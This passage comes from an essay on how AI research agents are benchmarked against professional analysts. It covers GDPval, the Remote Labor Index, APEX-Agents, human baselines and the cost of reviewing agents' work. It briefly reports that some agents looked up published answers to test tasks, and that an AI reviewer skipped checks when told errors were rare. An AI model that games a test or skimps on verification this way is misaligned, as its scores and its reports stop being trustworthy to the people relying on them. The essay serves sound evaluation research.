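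Blocking known sites helps only partly. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025) found that blocking Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, lowered accuracy on the affected questions by about 15%, but it also found signs that answers were leaking from elsewhere. Stronger agents may also be better at finding leaks. In CAISI's tests on Cybench, only o3 and GPT-5 solved challenges by finding published solutions, and GPT-5 did so more often.

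A frozen web gives better protection because a page stored before a task existed can't contain its answer key. FutureSearch also keeps most of its tasks private. The quarter of tasks based on published research are more exposed. For example, a news story that repeats Deloitte's figure may remain among the stored pages even after FutureSearch has blocked Deloitte's report.

For those tasks, what counts as cheating is also debatable. A client who wants a market estimate would be happy if the agent found one in a published Deloitte report. Blocking the report tests whether the agent could have done Deloitte's work, which matters for the claim about replacing analysts. But it also makes the agent do work that a sensible analyst would skip.

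### What freezing gives and what it removes

The main benefit of a frozen web is that researchers can repeat a test and give two agents nearly the same evidence. They can change only the model, or only the program around it, and see what difference it makes. On the live web, an agent might do poorly just because an important page was down that day.

What the models know can still change after the pages are frozen. When Bosse and colleagues gave the models their tasks without any tools, the models averaged 0.61 on validating claims, compared with 0.62 for agents that could search the live web, so those tasks were a poor test of research. But the models could hardly derive any numbers or gather any evidence from memory.

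A stored web also makes research look tidier than it is. Bosse and colleagues point out that designers can predict the path to the right answer and store the pages it requires, but they can't predict all the paths to wrong ones. If a misleading market report is missing from the store, no agent can fall for it. Missing pages can also hold back an agent that takes a clever approach nobody foresaw.

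The agents in Deep Research Bench also lack some of an analyst's ordinary tools. They still can't click through a website, and they have no access to clients' systems or paid databases. Nor can they use news that appeared after the crawl, though an analyst who follows a company may spend much of her day on such news. Live testing would let agents use current news, but only an employer or a vendor can give them access to the systems and databases.

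The agents also cannot ask anyone for information. Before each task, a language model picks some advice for the agent from a list that FutureSearch wrote, partly because agents had been trying to phone or email people. Contacting people this way counts as a failure in the test because nobody is there to reply, although a phone call can be a sensible step for an analyst.

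## Grading finished work against that of professionals

Deep Research Bench grades short answers, such as a number, a list or a probability. An analyst's client usually receives a deliverable, a finished product such as a report, a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Two good analysts who estimate the size of the same market will write different reports, and neither will match a reference answer. Tests of this kind of work therefore need another standard, and the tests built so far give very different results. GPT-5.5 scores 85% on one and 6% on another.

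### Preference, rubrics and acceptance

Suppose an agent and an experienced analyst each write a report on the market for home batteries. In a blind preference test, a grader who knows the industry reads both without knowing who wrote which, and chooses the better one. The grader can consider qualities that are hard to write down, such as whether the report answers what the client really wanted to know. But the result depends on the quality of the human report, because an agent's report can beat a careless one and still be unfit to use.

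A rubric gives the grader a list of criteria instead of another piece of work to compare against. This makes grading more consistent, but a grader who follows the list will overlook any mistake it doesn't cover. It is also hard to know what a good score is. Professionals scored 77.2% on ten FrontierFinance tasks but only 27.79 out of 100 on OmegaUse-OfficeVal, so an agent that scores 60% could be doing worse than professionals or much better, depending on the benchmark.

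A designer can also ask graders whether a client would accept the work. This comes closest to testing whether an agent could replace an analyst, because an employer who has to redo the agent's report saves little. But there is usually no real client, so the grader has to imagine one, and clients vary in what they will accept.

Designers who use rubrics must also decide how to turn the marks into a score. Take an agent that meets each of 20 criteria 95% of the time, and suppose that its errors are independent. Then

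P(meets all 20) = 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

The same agent has an average mark of 95%, meets at least 18 of the 20 criteria in 92% of its reports, and meets all 20 in 36%. Its designers could truthfully report any of these figures. To meet all 20 criteria in nine reports out of ten, it would have to meet each one about 99.5% of the time. In practice errors tend to cluster, because one misread table can cause an agent to miss several criteria, and this raises the share of perfect reports.

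Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reports results under the strict rule for GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over professional documents. GPT-6 Astra met every criterion on 31% of attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol on 27%. If each task had 20 independent criteria, 31% would correspond to meeting each of them about 94% of the time. Whether the strict rule is fair depends on the criteria, because a client can fix a missing chart title in a minute, but a market size in the wrong currency makes the report useless.

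### How GDPval works

The best-known test of blind preference is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it includes the occupations with the highest total wages, excluding those in which less than 60% of the tasks are digital. This gives 44 occupations, including lawyers, registered nurses, and financial and investment analysts.

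Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, based on work from their own careers. Each task has a request, often some reference files, and the deliverable the professional produced. In one task, described by Brand and Burnham, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a prospective client. The prices are in a spreadsheet, but the agent has to find the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web.

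OpenAI has published the requests and files for 220 tasks, five per occupation, and the main results come from this public set. Only five of the tasks are for financial and investment analysts, so the overall score measures office work in general. It is still more relevant to analysts than the list of occupations suggests, because Brand and Burnham found that over half of the tasks involve research and rely on live web access.

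That access also makes some tasks easier over time. About 5% of the tasks assume a date that has since passed. One requires an outlook on the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is much easier to write now that the half-year is over.

The graders came from the same occupation as the task. They saw the request, the files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour. Each model attempted each task three times and three people graded each attempt, making 1,980 comparisons per model. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

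### What a win rate means

Experts often disagree about which deliverable is better. Patwardhan and colleagues counted a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and defined the agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their verdicts. Average agreement was 71%. Two graders who picked winners by coin toss would have agreed 50% of the time.

OpenAI usually reports the share of comparisons in which the model wins or ties. Because ties count, a model equal to the professionals would score above 50%. If two equally good experts tied in 14% of comparisons, each would win 43% and score 57%. In September 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%, so it was further behind the professionals than it first appears.

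The gap closed within months. By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gave 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. All three models clearly beat or match the professional's work in most comparisons, but their order is uncertain because the margin of error with 220 tasks is several points.

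A model may not be able to go much higher. Suppose that one deliverable in each pair really is better, and that each grader picks the wrong one with probability e. Two graders agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.71, which gives e ≈ 0.18

A model whose work was better on every task would then win only about 82% of the time. This estimate is crude because it leaves out ties and relies on agreement rates from 2025. But it suggests that GPT-5.5's score is close to the highest this method can record, and that further progress would hardly show.

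OpenAI's more recent *GPT‑5.6* (2026) instead reports results from GDPval-AA v2, an adaptation of GDPval by Artificial Analysis that rates models on the Elo scale used in chess. On that scale, a player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64% of their games. GPT-5.6 Sol was rated 1,748, close to Claude Fable 5's 1,760 and 254 points above GPT-5.5, so it should beat GPT-5.5 about four times in five.

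Brand and Burnham explain that in the original version of this adaptation, a language model compares the models' deliverables with each other, not with human work. Such ratings can keep rising after scores on GDPval itself have reached their maximum, but they don't show how an agent compares with a professional. The latest figure that does appears to be the 84.9% from April.

Newer models do not always rate higher. Artificial Analysis rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which means Astra should lose to Sol 56% of the time. Astra took 24 turns per task, while Sol took 45 and Claude Opus 5 took 60. Stopping early may have lowered Astra's rating, as it seems to have lowered some models' scores on Deep Research Bench.

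### How much depends on the file

Claude Opus 4.1 did best on deliverables that were PDFs, spreadsheets or slides, and GPT-5 did best on plain text. The types of task also differ between formats, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of formatting, but an experiment by Patwardhan and colleagues suggests that appearance matters a good deal.

More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. The researchers wrote a general prompt that told the model to convert its pages to images, inspect them and fix any problems. This eliminated the squares and reduced the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors from 86% to 64%. GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points, but better formatting may not explain the whole gain, because the prompt also told the model to check its work for correctness.

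Graders are right to count how a report looks, because clients care about it. But a few paragraphs of formatting advice produced a gain of this size, which matters when judging whether agents can replace analysts. A preference score combines the quality of the analysis with the quality of the slides, and an employer can get well-formatted slides from a template.

### Tests with much lower scores

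*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced a different kind of test. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients on Upwork. The projects cover 23 fields and over 6,000 hours of work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts their combined value at $144,000.

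The agent receives the client's brief and files and has to produce the whole deliverable. One project, a 3D model of a pair of earbuds with five animations, took a freelancer 60 hours. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would consider the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

At launch in October 2025, the best agent's rate was 2.5% (six projects). In mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% (38 projects) for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder gives 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project.

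Some of this rise comes from a better setup. Brand and Burnham note that the first agents had only one hour per project and little of the software they needed. In the latest round they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the work until it passed. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times the usual amount, because it costs more to run. Still, Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after earlier improvements to the setup, so better models probably account for much of the increase since then.

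An automation rate of 100% is also the wrong standard for these agents. If a second freelancer of equal skill did all 240 projects, the evaluators would surely prefer the original freelancer's work some of the time. The second freelancer's rate, if someone measured it, would be a fairer target.

The tasks in APEX-Agents are closer to analysts' work. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to help train AI models, had investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers write all 480. In one, the agent must value the payments that shareholders would receive if a company became a real-estate investment trust. The agent works in a simulated office file system that also holds documents about other companies and unfinished projects. About 90% of the tasks call for a written answer instead of a file, and a language model checks the answer against a rubric of facts.

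Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on APEX-Agents in February 2026, at 30%, and the best score in July was 43.5%. Brand and Burnham give two reasons why these scores may understate the agents' ability. The task writers used language models to make the tasks harder, which may have made them less typical of real work. The agents also had to manage 79 special-purpose tools, many of which only repackaged Python tools that the models could probably have used better directly.

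Agents' Last Exam covers long professional workflows in 55 fields, and its scores depend heavily on how people run the test. The best score at its June 2026 launch was 24%. A month later, OpenAI reported 46.9% for GPT-5.5, which had come out in April, and 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Unless the launch results left out GPT-5.5, a different scoring rule or setup must explain most of the increase.

Even OpenAI's own figures for Claude Fable 5 differ: it reported 40.5% in July but 48.7% in its September announcement of *GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra leads the September table with 59.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 55.5%.

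### Checking automatic graders against people

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so designers would like a language model to do it. For GDPval, OpenAI trained a grader based on GPT-5 that compares two deliverables using a rubric. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other.

A high agreement rate does not show that an automated grader is nearly as good as a person. If experts prefer the human's work in 90% of comparisons, a grader that always picks the human will agree with them 90% of the time without examining the work. Agreement is therefore highest for weak models, and it is least informative about the close comparisons that matter most.

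OpenAI's grader agreed less with experts when it judged strong OpenAI models, which fits other evidence that models grade their own work more generously. It also could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 public tasks. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes the grader as not yet reliable enough to replace experts.

The Center for AI Safety ran a harder check on a judge for the Remote Labor Index. The judge, an agent, opened both deliverables in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers set its threshold so that it accepted about as much work from four earlier models as people did, then had it judge two newer models.

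| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it exaggerated how good the new ones were by a factor of two to three. A project to redesign a bathroom shows how this can happen. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the new room, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the model to notice this, and current agents are still poor at using such software.

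In analysts' work, an automatic grader could be fooled by a polished chart that doesn't come from the attached spreadsheet. Automatic graders are probably safer where the rubric consists of plain facts, as in APEX-Agents. In general, though, a designer who uses one should have people regrade a sample of each new model's work, because a grader that judged last year's models accurately may still misjudge this year's.

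### Why the scores are so far apart

GPT-5.5 took several of these tests, so their results can be compared for a single model. It scored 84.9% on GDPval, 46.9% on Agents' Last Exam and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. On OpenAI's internal tests, it scored 88.5% on investment-banking modelling tasks and 31.3% on management consulting. The programs around the model varied, but they are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

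The table compares the three tests that Brand and Burnham reviewed, with the best results since.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical output | documents, spreadsheets, slides | written answers | designs, video, audio, 3D models |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Information supplied | only what is needed | much that is irrelevant | only what is needed |
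| Access to the web | yes | no | yes |
| Grader | experts | language model | human evaluators |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |
| Best later score | 84.9% (April) | 43.5% (July) | 15.8% (mid-2026) |

The Remote Labor Index and GDPval set almost the same standard. The Remote Labor Index's evaluators accept work that is at least as good as the professional's, and GDPval counts wins and ties against the professional's work. The difference between acceptance and preference therefore can't explain why scores on the Remote Labor Index are nearly 80 points lower.

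Taken literally, acceptance may even be an easier standard than beating a professional. Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to rate GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a professional's. The most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but not as good as the human's. In 23% of the ratings, the expert thought the model's version was better, and in about 29% the expert rated it bad or catastrophic. Since GPT-5's win rate was 39%, it lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so no more than about 18% of its work was both worse than the human's and unfit for use. An employer who only wanted usable work would have been much happier with GPT-5 than its win rate suggests. However, roughly 3% of the losses were catastrophic, with errors such as recommending fraud or giving a wrong diagnosis, and an employer might not be willing to take that risk.

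Task length is also a weak explanation. Within GDPval, models did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. But APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three tests and much lower scores than GDPval. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall with length. Agents failed at some tasks that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music, and finished in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours.

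The kind of output required better explains the low scores on the Remote Labor Index. The index is limited to projects whose results people can judge by looking or listening, so most of them require design tools, video editors or 3D software. Few analysts do such work. The low scores are good evidence about freelance designers and animators, but weak evidence that analysts are safe from replacement.

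For analysts, the most important difference is probably how much context the agent receives. GDPval's prompts are thorough, and its graders rated 89% of them as well specified. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much this helps by cutting the prompts to 42% of their length on average, removing hints such as where to find the data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context.

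This experiment is more convincing than a comparison between benchmarks because the underlying tasks stayed the same. APEX-Agents similarly requires agents to find the useful documents among irrelevant ones. But GPT-5 is now several generations old, and repeating the experiment with a current model would show whether the weakness remains.

### How reports fail once the search is over

An agent can find the right sources and still hand in a poor report. GDPval's graders explained their choices in writing, and in the conference version of their paper Patwardhan and colleagues used a model to sort these explanations into types of failure. Added up into three groups, as shares of all deliverables, they come to:

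| Failure | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing parts or wrong format | 8.5% | 10.0% | 23.4% | 22.6% |
| Broken formatting or unusable files | 3.5% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 9.0% |
| Factual errors | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

For every model, the graders complained far more often that something was missing than that something was false. Gemini and Grok often failed to provide a promised file. GPT-5's largest single problem was omitting requested content, at 5.4%. FutureSearch's agents made the same kind of omission in 2024 when they left out ChatGPT's business customers.

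The low rate of factual errors may understate how often the agent got facts wrong. A grader can see at once that a chart is missing, but to catch a wrong market share she has to trace it to its source, which she may not do in the hour or two she spends on a comparison. Each explanation also got only one label, so a report with a missing table and a false number was counted under only one of those problems. Many explanations fitted none of these types. The figures show why experts preferred the human's work, but they don't count everything that was wrong with the agent's.

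### Tasks that come ready to do

Epoch AI analysts Brand and Burnham judged in February 2026 that the tasks in GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index were too self-contained to indicate full automation. In all three tests, the agent gets one prompt and hands in one set of results, and nobody answers its questions or comments on a draft. The tasks are also separate from any company's policies, strategy and other projects, and the task writers removed confidential data, which may have made the material simpler than the original.

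OpenAI concedes much of this, giving the example of a lawyer who may have to talk to her client before deciding that a legal brief is the right thing to write. GDPval's tasks start after that conversation. GDPval also leaves out tasks that require a lot of unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or communication with other people.

Brand and Burnham expected that if agents reached top scores on all three tests, professional work would change as programming has, with people doing fewer tasks themselves and spending more time planning, delegating and checking. They expected agents to take longest to reach top scores on the Remote Labor Index.

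Brand and Burnham also expected higher scores to go with greater usefulness, and the results since February fit this fairly well. The record scores on all three tests have risen, with the tests still in the same order, and there is some sign that usefulness has increased too. OpenAI reports that its finance team used GPT-5.5's coding tool, Codex, to go through 24,771 tax forms and finished two weeks earlier than the year before, and that an employee in another team saved five to ten hours a week on business reports. These are a vendor's own success stories, and they concern repetitive, well-defined tasks, where Brand and Burnham expected the gains to come.

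However, scores have risen faster than a reader of their article might have expected. The record on the Remote Labor Index almost quadrupled within months, from 4.17% to 15.8%. February's low scores are therefore weaker evidence that agents would need many years to do commissioned work.

Higher scores don't resolve the objection that GDPval's tasks are self-contained, because the scores come from those same tasks. An agent could score 100% and still be unable to work out that a client who asked for the size of the battery market needs to know which of two suppliers to buy. GPT-5's trouble with shortened prompts suggests that this was a weakness in 2025.

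The same limitation can also hide progress. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes the model as better at filling routine gaps from context and at asking a specific question when the answer could change the result. In Codex, it can send the question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If this works as described, it is a large step towards what analysts do, but an agent would get no credit for it in a test with a single prompt and nobody to answer questions. A better test would have a person play a client who knows what he wants but has left part of it out of the request. The grader would then judge the report by what the client needed, including the part he left out.

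## Human baselines and the cost of using an agent

GDPval's graders could compare each of the agent's files with a professional's, but FutureSearch's 2024 test had no human baseline. Mühlbacher and colleagues described what an ideal solution would look like, but they did not give analysts the tasks and score their work with the same rubric. So nobody knows whether o1-preview's average of 0.406 was half of what a competent analyst would have scored or nearly all of it. An analyst would probably have scored below 1, if only because of the mistake in the income question's rubric.

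Testing whether an agent can replace analysts requires a human baseline, meaning the measured performance, time and cost of people doing the same tasks under stated conditions. An agent that scores 0.4 might replace someone who scores 0.3 after two days, but not someone who scores 0.9 in an afternoon.

Many benchmark designers skip the human baseline or describe it poorly. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmarks that test AI on questions about images. Only 49 reported a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. Cost is one reason. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), which tests web agents on gathering and organising information, has no controlled baseline but estimates that one would cost $4,950, with one person doing each of 110 tasks at three hours a task and $15 an hour. Professionals cost much more. At GDPval's average of $361 a task, one attempt at each of its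 220 public tasks would cost about $79,000.

### Choosing the people and the conditions

Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, developers should report how many people took part in a human baseline, how they were recruited, what qualifications and resources they had, and how their test differed from the AI's. The same details matter when the participants are analysts, because each can change the result.

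The first choice in setting a human baseline is whose performance to measure. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing experiments, hired 24 experts and paid each to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. This baseline suits a test of research talent, but it is too high for judging whether agents can replace workers, since an agent could lose to the best expert attempt and still beat the person an employer would have hired.

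Benchmark designers also have to decide whether human participants may use AI. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can build working AI systems for business users, let its participants use a coding assistant running on Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them about four hours per task. The benchmark's own agent trailed the stronger of two human attempts on most tasks. Comparing agents with people who use AI is more realistic for an employer deciding whether to keep an analyst in 2026, because the analyst will have AI too. Comparing an agent with an unaided person shows what the technology can do, but understates how useful the person would be at work.

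Time and pay affect how hard people try. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR used baselines from professionals who earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others, with their screens recorded to prevent cheating. METR calculated task times from 286 successful attempts out of about 460, after excluding failures and attempts that were unsuitable for other reasons. This is a good way to measure how long a task takes somebody who can do it, but an employer also pays for failed attempts. If each attempt takes three hours and half succeed, each success costs six hours of wages on average.

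People's speeds also vary widely. For OmegaUse-OfficeVal, Zhou and colleagues timed two workers on each task, including any revisions after a quality check. If the slower worker took more than 1.3 times as long as the faster one, they hired a third.

### Mercor's accountants

Mercor, the company behind APEX-Agents, ran one of the few recent studies that measured professionals and agents on the same tasks. It hired 12 licensed accountants with an average of about five and a half years' experience (Barton, 2026, *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*). Each worked through four scenarios from a month-end close, when a company settles its accounts for the month. They had to find the right numbers in the company's files, do the calculations and hand in a table of results.

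The accountants, working without AI, averaged about 37%. Their scores ranged from 0% to about 90%, and most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helps accountants, but models alone did so well that there was no room left for improvement.

The gap in cost was even larger. Mercor priced the accountants' time at the median US wage for their occupation and calculated a cost of $10.35 per rubric criterion met, 49 times Claude's $0.21. Part of that ratio comes from the accountants' low scores, because their total wages are divided by only the criteria they met. Accountants who met every criterion in the same time would have cost roughly 0.37 × $10.35 = $3.83 per criterion, or 18 times as much as Claude.

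Twenty perfect attempts are also weaker evidence of reliability than they appear. They covered only four tasks, and even if they were independent, they would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 14% at 95% confidence. An agent with that failure rate would have about a 5% chance of completing 20 independent attempts without a failure.

Barton argues that the results do not show that accountants are replaceable. Mercor adapted the tasks from its benchmark *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), introduced in July, in which experts planted traps and contradictions in each company's files. The designers made the tasks harder for models by adding requirements that are easy to overlook, and a single overlooked number could ruin several later answers. This favoured models over people, because newer models are very good at this sort of detail. The task writers had predicted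 that a junior accountant would score only 30% and a mid-level one 55%, so an average of 37% mostly reflects how hard the tasks and the scoring were.

The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and had not worked with the company before. At work, someone who has closed the same books for two years knows which supplier always invoices late, and a supervisor catches some of what she misses. The study left out talking to clients and working out which questions to ask. Barton still expects large changes in accounting, even if models stop improving today.

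Claude's perfect score applies only to the simplified tasks. In July, Benchek and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5, the best model on the full benchmark, met 56.4% of the criteria on average, and that no model got more than 2.6% of the tasks completely right in all eight attempts. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* now lists a top score of 71.5%, on a set of 100 tasks instead of the original 160.

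Mercor, which describes its business as helping AI laboratories and other companies train models with human expertise, has a commercial interest in this subject. Fortune (2026) found job postings on its site offering finance experts up to $150 an hour. A finding that existing tests are too easy for models helps to sell harder ones, and Barton ends by arguing that new benchmarks should measure work that people cannot do. This interest is no reason to doubt the scores, but it makes it worth having someone else repeat the study with ordinary accounting tasks.

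### Reviewing the work and redoing what fails

Mercor's $0.21 covers only the agent's output. An employer would also pay somebody to check it. Patwardhan and colleagues included this cost for GDPval by imagining a professional who asks a model for a draft, reviews it, and does the whole task herself if the draft is not good enough:

expected time = model time + review time + failure rate × human time

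Suppose the task takes a person 400 minutes, review takes 100, and the model's own time is negligible. If 40% of drafts succeed, the expected time is 100 + 0.6 × 400 = 340 minutes, a saving of only 15%. If 85% succeed, it falls to 100 + 0.15 × 400 = 160 minutes. The break-even point is a success rate of 25%, where the time saved on good drafts equals the time spent reviewing all of them. Below that, the professional would finish sooner without the model.

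On GDPval's public tasks, the professional's work took 404 minutes on average and review took 109. GDPval counted a draft as a success if graders preferred it to the professional's version.

| Model | Success rate | Speed of model alone | Speed with review, one try | Speed with review, repeated tries | Cost advantage, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× | 0.90× |
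| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× | 1.13× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× | 1.18× |

GPT-4o was the fastest and cheapest of the four, costing less than a five-thousandth as much as the human. But it was the only one that made the work slower and more expensive overall, because someone had to read and discard seven out of eight drafts.

The figures for repeated tries hold only if each new draft has the same chance of success as the last. They are optimistic if an agent tends to fail on the same tasks every time, as Deep Research did on Mind2Web 2, though a professional might raise the chance of success by improving her prompt between tries.

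The calculation probably also understates the speedup from GPT-5, because it treats every draft that lost to the professional's version as useless. At most about 18% of the model's drafts were both worse than the human's and unfit for use. If the professional redid only that 18%, she would work about 2.2 times as fast as without the model. She might also repair a bad draft instead of starting again. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) shows that the speedup ranges from 1.12 if every failed draft needs a full redo to 3.56 if repairs take no time.

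Lijo points out that a professional who spends 109 minutes reviewing each draft can work at most 404/109 ≈ 3.7 times as fast as before, even if every draft is perfect. GPT-5.5's win-or-tie rate of 84.9% gives a speedup of about 2.2, including 11 minutes for the model to run, the average that Artificial Analysis measured for GPT-5.5 on long office tasks in June 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 took about 23 minutes, so model time is no longer quite negligible, but review takes far longer.

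The 109-minute figure is uncertain because it comes from graders comparing deliverables on a task they had not graded before. A supervisor might need less time to read a single report from a familiar agent, or more to trace every number to its source. Supervisors often review human work too, but Patwardhan and colleagues left that time out. If reviewing the professional's version also took 109 minutes, GPT-5's speedup would rise from 1.12 to 1.20.

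Model prices are now so low that they hardly affect the decision to use an agent. In *DeepFinance* (2026), a test of the research that investors do before a large deal, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 54.3% at an average cost of $1.17 per completed task. A task counted as completed if the agent handed something in, whether or not a client could use it. At about $54 an hour, the average wage implied by GDPval's figures, $1.17 pays for 78 seconds of a reviewer's time. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), every model met more than 85% of the criteria on average, but the best, Claude Opus 5.5, met all of them in only 69% of its attempts. A supervisor would have to read every file to find the roughly one in three that fell short.

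### Errors that the reviewer misses

GDPval's formula assumes that the reviewer notices every bad draft. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. To include missed errors, one can add another term:

expected cost = model cost + review cost + rate of detected failures × cost of redoing the task + rate of missed failures × cost of a missed failure

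If the reviewer in the earlier example with an 85% success rate catches four out of five bad drafts, she redoes 12% of the reports, and 3% go to the client with a serious fault. Measured in minutes of work, the average cost per report is 100 + 0.12 × 400 = 148 minutes before counting the damage from those faults. If each fault takes ten hours to put right, the average rises to 166 minutes, still well below the 400 minutes for human work. If each fault costs the equivalent of 200 hours, the average is 508 minutes, and human work would have been cheaper. The two options break even at 140 hours per fault, or about $7,500 at GDPval's average wage. A wrong market size in a report on a possible acquisition could easily cost more than that.

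People make mistakes too, so a fair comparison counts only the extra ones the agent makes. If an analyst working alone lets a serious fault through in 2% of her reports, the agent adds one percentage point, and the break-even loss per serious fault triples to 420 hours. If she lets one through in 4%, the agent is faster and lets through fewer serious faults. To make this comparison, an employer has to measure people's errors as well as their time, but few human baselines include both.

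Lijo applies the same reasoning to an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues deliberately gave consultants a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and got the right answer 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and got it right 60% of the time. GPT-4 therefore saved 11.5 minutes per task but made a wrong answer 24.5 percentage points more likely, so using it made sense only if somebody could find and fix a wrong answer in less than 11.5 / 0.245 ≈ 47 minutes. GPT-4 is long obsolete, but the example shows that a study can report a 30% time saving even when the work is too inaccurate for clients to accept.

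The cost of a missed error also depends on the chance that anyone finds it. Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, had agents audit the books of invented Brazilian companies. They priced many of the missed defects by the legal penalty and the probability of a tax audit, and each false alarm at 250 reais of professional time. With an assumed 5% chance of a tax audit, the better agent cost about 5,100 reais more per company than a conventional program that applied fixed rules. With the same agent results but a 40% chance, it cost about 3,300 reais less, though that difference could be due to luck. They treat these results as exploratory because the agents could open a file that hinted at the defects.

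Reviewers may also check less carefully when they trust the agent. According to Stanford GSB, junior accountants are more likely than senior ones to accept AI output at face value, even when the system flags it as uncertain. Lijo found a similar effect in an AI reviewer that checked company briefs for planted errors. In one test, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When he told the reviewer the true rate, it caught every error. When he told it the rate was 3%, it did not check 29 of the 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

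### Reducing the cost of review

Review would take much less time if people could safely check only some of the output. Suppose 1% of an agent's reports are faulty and review catches every fault. In the running example, reviewing everything takes 104 minutes per report, including redoing the faulty ones. Reviewing one report in ten at random takes about 10 minutes per report on average and lets through faults in 0.9% of reports. Sampling saves time overall unless a missed fault leads to more than about 173 hours of lost time.

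The firm first needs evidence that the failure rate is that low. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, the highest acceptable rate, the firm must check about 3/r reports and find them all correct. For a rate of 1%, that is about 300 reports of the same kind, or 500 hours of review at 100 minutes each. A firm that produces thousands of similar reports a year can do this, but a consultancy whose projects are all different may never collect 300 comparable reports.

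Simple retrieval is a good candidate for checking by sample instead of in full. In Lijo's experiment, the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote 140 briefs with figures from three companies' filings and made no errors, which puts its failure rate below about 2.1%. At the stakes he had set, checking every line was worthwhile only if the failure rate was above 4.5%, so the firm could have skipped the line-by-line review.

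An agent can also help by flagging the doubtful parts of its work. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested four models on the kind of document work that financial firms do every day. When the tool stated no confidence, a person had to check all of its output to be sure of keeping errors below 1%. Requiring the tool to cite its sources and state its confidence cut the share that needed checking to 49%, and errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 setups. Having the model check its own work cut the share further, to 44%, but errors stayed within the limit in only 16 of 20. When the task was to summarise real filings, the stated confidence was hardly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Analysts' reports resemble summaries more than forms, so stated confidence is unlikely to show which parts of them need checking.

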